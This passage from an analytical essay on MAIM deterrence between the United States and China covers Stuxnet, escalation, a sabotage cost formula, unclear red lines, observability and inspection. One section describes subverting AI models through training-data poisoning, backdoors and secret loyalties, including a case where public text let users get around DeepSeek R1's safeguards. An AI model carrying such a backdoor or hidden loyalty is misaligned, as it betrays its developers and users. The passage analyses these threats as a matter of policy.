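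The researchers underestimated how many centrifuges of this type Iran could build. They estimated, as quoted in Iran Times, that it might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000, but by 2013 it had installed about 18,000. At the time of the estimate, Iran had deployed 9,000, lost about another 1,000 in routine operation and lost 1,000 more to Stuxnet. By the researchers' estimate, that would have left materials for only 1,000 to 4,000 more, so the loss to Stuxnet looked as if it might hurt Iran later.

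Stuxnet also spread to computers outside Iran, and a security company in Belarus discovered it in June 2010. Experts everywhere could then study how it worked. In 2012 hackers erased data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, and other hackers disrupted the websites of American banks. American officials blamed Iran for both campaigns, and many analysts saw them as retaliation.

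The attacks on Iran's program later became more violent. In April 2021 a bomb, which most observers attributed to Israel, destroyed the power supply at Natanz and damaged thousands of centrifuges. Iran responded by restricting inspectors' access and enriching uranium to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. In June 2025 American aircraft bombed Natanz and two other nuclear sites, and American estimates of the delay ranged from a few months to about two years. Iran's enemies had climbed most of the escalation ladder in less than 20 years, and at each step the program had recovered enough for them to attack it again.

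### Sabotaging the model itself

An attacker can also damage a model rather than the machines that run it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides such attacks into sabotage, which makes a model less capable, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker.

Sabotage of a model's abilities is fairly easy to detect because developers measure performance throughout training. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a developer can restart training from the last good copy. An attack that spoils two weeks of training before anyone notices sets the developer back about two weeks.

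Subversion is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne describe three forms:

- A biased model favors one side in all its answers, for example by underestimating China's army. Ordinary tests can reveal this.
- A model with a backdoor behaves normally until it meets a particular phrase or situation. It might then write computer code with a hidden flaw.
- A model with a secret loyalty works for the attacker in many different situations and needs no such signal. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the ability to do this, but that later ones may have it.

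The main way to subvert a model is to poison its training data by adding documents that teach it unwanted behavior. In one experiment, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, though they made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne infer that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. This is an extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiment had 13 billion weights and the best current models may have a hundred times as many.

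At least one person has poisoned a widely used model. A security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, and DeepSeek's R1 model learned from it, which let users get around the model's safeguards. This shows an outsider can influence a major model without breaking into the company, but a way around safeguards is much simpler than a hidden loyalty to a foreign state.

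Developers have four kinds of defense, none of them well developed. They can protect the computers and staff involved in training, check where their data came from, examine the finished model for suspicious behavior, and monitor it in use in case they missed something.

A hidden backdoor is useful to a spy but cannot deter anyone until the target learns it exists. Once the target knows, it can retrain the model or stop using it. Delaney suggests that China might achieve much the same effect just by claiming to have tampered with American models. Such a claim would take almost no effort and would be hard to disprove. The American army might then hesitate to rely on its own AI, much as the CIA hoped its altered technology would make Soviet engineers distrust everything they had stolen.

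### When sabotage pays

A simple calculation shows what a government would have to estimate before attacking. Sabotage pays if

*s* × *p* × *L* > *e* × *E*

Here *s* is the chance that the sabotage succeeds, *p* is the chance that the rival's project would otherwise bring it dominance, and *L* is the loss that dominance would cause. The chance that the attack leads to escalation is *e*, and the loss from that escalation is *E*. The left side is the expected loss the attack prevents, and the right side is the expected loss from attacking.

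Suppose that *L* is 100 and *E* is 80, in any unit that measures both.

| Situation | *s* | *p* | *e* | Loss prevented | Cost of attacking | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Sabotage is less likely to succeed | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6 | 8 | No |
| The project is less dangerous | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 8 | No |
| The rival is more likely to hit back | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 10 | 12 | No |

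These numbers are invented, but they show that small changes can reverse the answer. If the other values stay at their starting points, the attack is no longer worthwhile once *s* falls below 0.4, *p* falls below 0.16 or *e* rises above 0.125. No intelligence service could reliably tell a 15 percent chance of dominance from a 20 percent one.

Success in this formula means preventing dominance, which is much harder than breaking equipment. If Chinese developers are eight months behind, sabotage that delays the leading American project by six months still leaves them two months behind. They would need a delay of more than eight months to get ahead, assuming nobody sabotaged them in return. MIRI's critique reports that in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a future AI race, the United States and China often sabotaged each other. This slowed both sides, but the critique's author had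 not seen it stop AI development. The exercises were few, and the players could not know how well real attacks would work.

The threatened country can also change the result by protecting its data centers, which lowers *s*, or by promising severe retaliation, which raises *e*. Wildeford and Delaney present this as a risky alternative strategy for the United States in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

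Delaney later estimated the chance that the whole arrangement would work. He gave a 70 percent chance that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If China did expect this, he saw a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months. If it did so, he saw a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, but they show how the arrangement could be likely to fail even if each step is more likely than not.

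### Unclear red lines

AI development has no line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, where each side knows it must not launch its missiles. Wildeford and Delaney warn that a country could advance by small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

Labs are already automating AI research gradually, and no single month between February and December 2025 stands out as the moment to attack. Employees at American labs told Harris and Harris that AI had written up to half of their lab's code by February, and that they expected it to reach three quarters by the end of the year. In December, the creator of Claude Code said AI had written all of his own contributions.

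Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous research by a huge fleet of AIs is a usable red line, and that getting from there to superintelligence would probably take months or years. They also argue that threats can work without precise limits. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has shut down the American power grid. But a blackout is obvious immediately, while a foreign government might not learn for weeks that a company had removed the last people from its research process.

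In its critique, MIRI objects that full automation is also about the last point at which anyone could still react. It proposes earlier limits on advanced chip factories or on how many chips a country may gather in one place. Other governments could monitor these limits more easily, but the limits would also hold back a great deal of harmless and useful AI.

### What each side can see

Spy satellites can find a large data center by its heat. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, with their cooling, use about 150 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and all of that power becomes heat. But satellites cannot show whether the chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. They also cannot detect better training methods, which can matter as much as more chips.

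The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold considers this the most serious problem with the proposal. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he writes that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack without cause, or might miss a new type of model and fail to act in time. Senior American officials said that DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them in January 2025, although the company had published technical reports on its earlier models.

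Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without their proposal. That is true, but wrong information does more harm when governments have promised to act on it. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect that rivals under mutual threat will agree to let each other see more.

Arnold thinks that American labs are easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, because China's counterintelligence services face fewer legal limits and Chinese companies must assist the state. Harris and Harris write that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American lab, but they rely largely on interviews with unnamed insiders, who are more likely to know about weak security than about the presence of spies. One advantage for the United States is that many Chinese models are open-weight.

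China may therefore be better able than the United States to see when a rival is close to superintelligence. The United States would have to choose between trusting weak evidence and risking that it might notice too late. Hendrycks and Khoja propose verification for both sides, which would reduce this difference, but they do not explain how deterrence would work while the difference lasts.

### Dispersed and hidden computing

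Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could make training harder to sabotage by moving it underground or spreading it over many sites. Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither rival could destroy the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the biggest projects will remain exposed for now, because their data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to bury easily. Protecting them would take time and money away from research. If only a few sites could train the most advanced model, an attacker would not need to hit hundreds of targets. Their argument is reasonable for the near future, but the UAE is already considering underground data centers after the Iranian strikes of 2026.

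Better protection of AI projects could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes deterrence as a promising way to slow AI development, but warns that if projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles. A state would then have no effective way to warn a rival short of an act of war.

Some of the advice that follows from MAIM therefore sounds strange. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Delaney adds that a government that wants MAIM to work should not aim for level 5, the highest on RAND's security scale, because rivals need to be able to look inside and interfere. But a weakness that let China interfere with a company's project as a warning would also let in Chinese thieves, North Koreans and criminals.

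Researchers at RAND recommend nearly the opposite. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each to disperse and protect its own in case the promise fails. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to discourage an attack. This approach does not depend on spotting a critical moment in a rival's laboratory, but it would not stop a country that was about to lose control of its own AI, which is one of the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent.

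### Pressure to strike early

A government that waits learns more about a rival's project but may lose the ability to stop it. In the earlier formula, *p* rises over time while *s* falls. Suppose *L*, *E* and *e* keep their starting values, so the downside of attacking is always 8.

| Stage of the rival's project | *s* | *p* | Loss prevented | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | No |
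| Middle | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10 | Yes |
| Late | 0.2 | 0.35 | 7 | No |

The attack is worthwhile only midway through the rival's project, and a government may not know which stage the project has reached. If it fears missing its chance, it will be tempted to attack early. The rival may anticipate this and strike first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues warned that this could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

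Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would feel this pressure anyway, and that an agreed escalation ladder gives them options short of war. A small cyberattack can show that a government is serious and leave time to negotiate, but only if the other side also considers it small. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Missiles would be even more ambiguous, because the main Chinese missiles that can reach the continental United States are nuclear weapons, and American officers would have minutes to guess what an incoming one was carrying.

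### What China is thought to believe

MAIM requires both governments to believe that superintelligence could be decisive. If Chinese leaders do not believe this, they have little reason to risk a war to stop it, and may not take an American threat seriously.

American analysts report that many influential Chinese people do not share this belief. According to Delaney, they are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that larger language models will lead to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that most reports describe Chinese experts as expecting gradual competition, in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. These are secondhand summaries, but they fit Beijing's published plans, which hardly mention AGI.

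Chinese leaders could change their minds quickly after a shocking demonstration of what AI can do. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese intelligence analysts already understand the stakes as well as American analysts do, but analysts can understand an argument long before their leaders are willing to act on it.

### Inspection instead of spying

Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of sabotage will lead rivals to accept inspections, so they no longer have to rely on spies. They take as their example the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which let its members fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory to look for military preparations. China never joined, the United States left in 2020, and Russia left in 2021.

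AI companies would not want foreign inspectors to read their code. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect a site instead and report only whether the developer was keeping to the agreed limits. In principle, neither side would learn the other's secrets. But both would have to trust the inspecting AI, and each would worry that the other had poisoned the AI's training data, so they would first need a way to check the AI itself.

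MIRI argues that the plan is circular. A government must know that a rival has crossed a line before it can credibly threaten an attack, but under MAIM it uses that threat to get the inspections it needs to find out. It could avoid this by threatening something else, such as the rival's other industries, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have good reason to resist.

The National Institute for Public Policy, a conservative American research group, has other objections to inspection. It argues that arms control inspectors check that nobody exceeds a limit on weapons, whereas AI is a general technology with thousands of civilian uses. It also argues that China is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. An agreement that slowed China and the United States equally would not give China this advantage, but each country would have to be sure that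 the other was complying.

Iran's nuclear program offers some evidence on whether inspection can do more than sabotage. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran reduced its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100 and let inspectors monitor them. The agreement took about 13 times as many machines out of use as Stuxnet had destroyed. Sanctions and the danger of an attack helped persuade Iran to negotiate, which supports Hendrycks and Khoja's view that threats can lead to cooperation. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the next year. Inspection was also easier at Natanz than it would be in a data center, because inspectors could count the centrifuges and measure the uranium.
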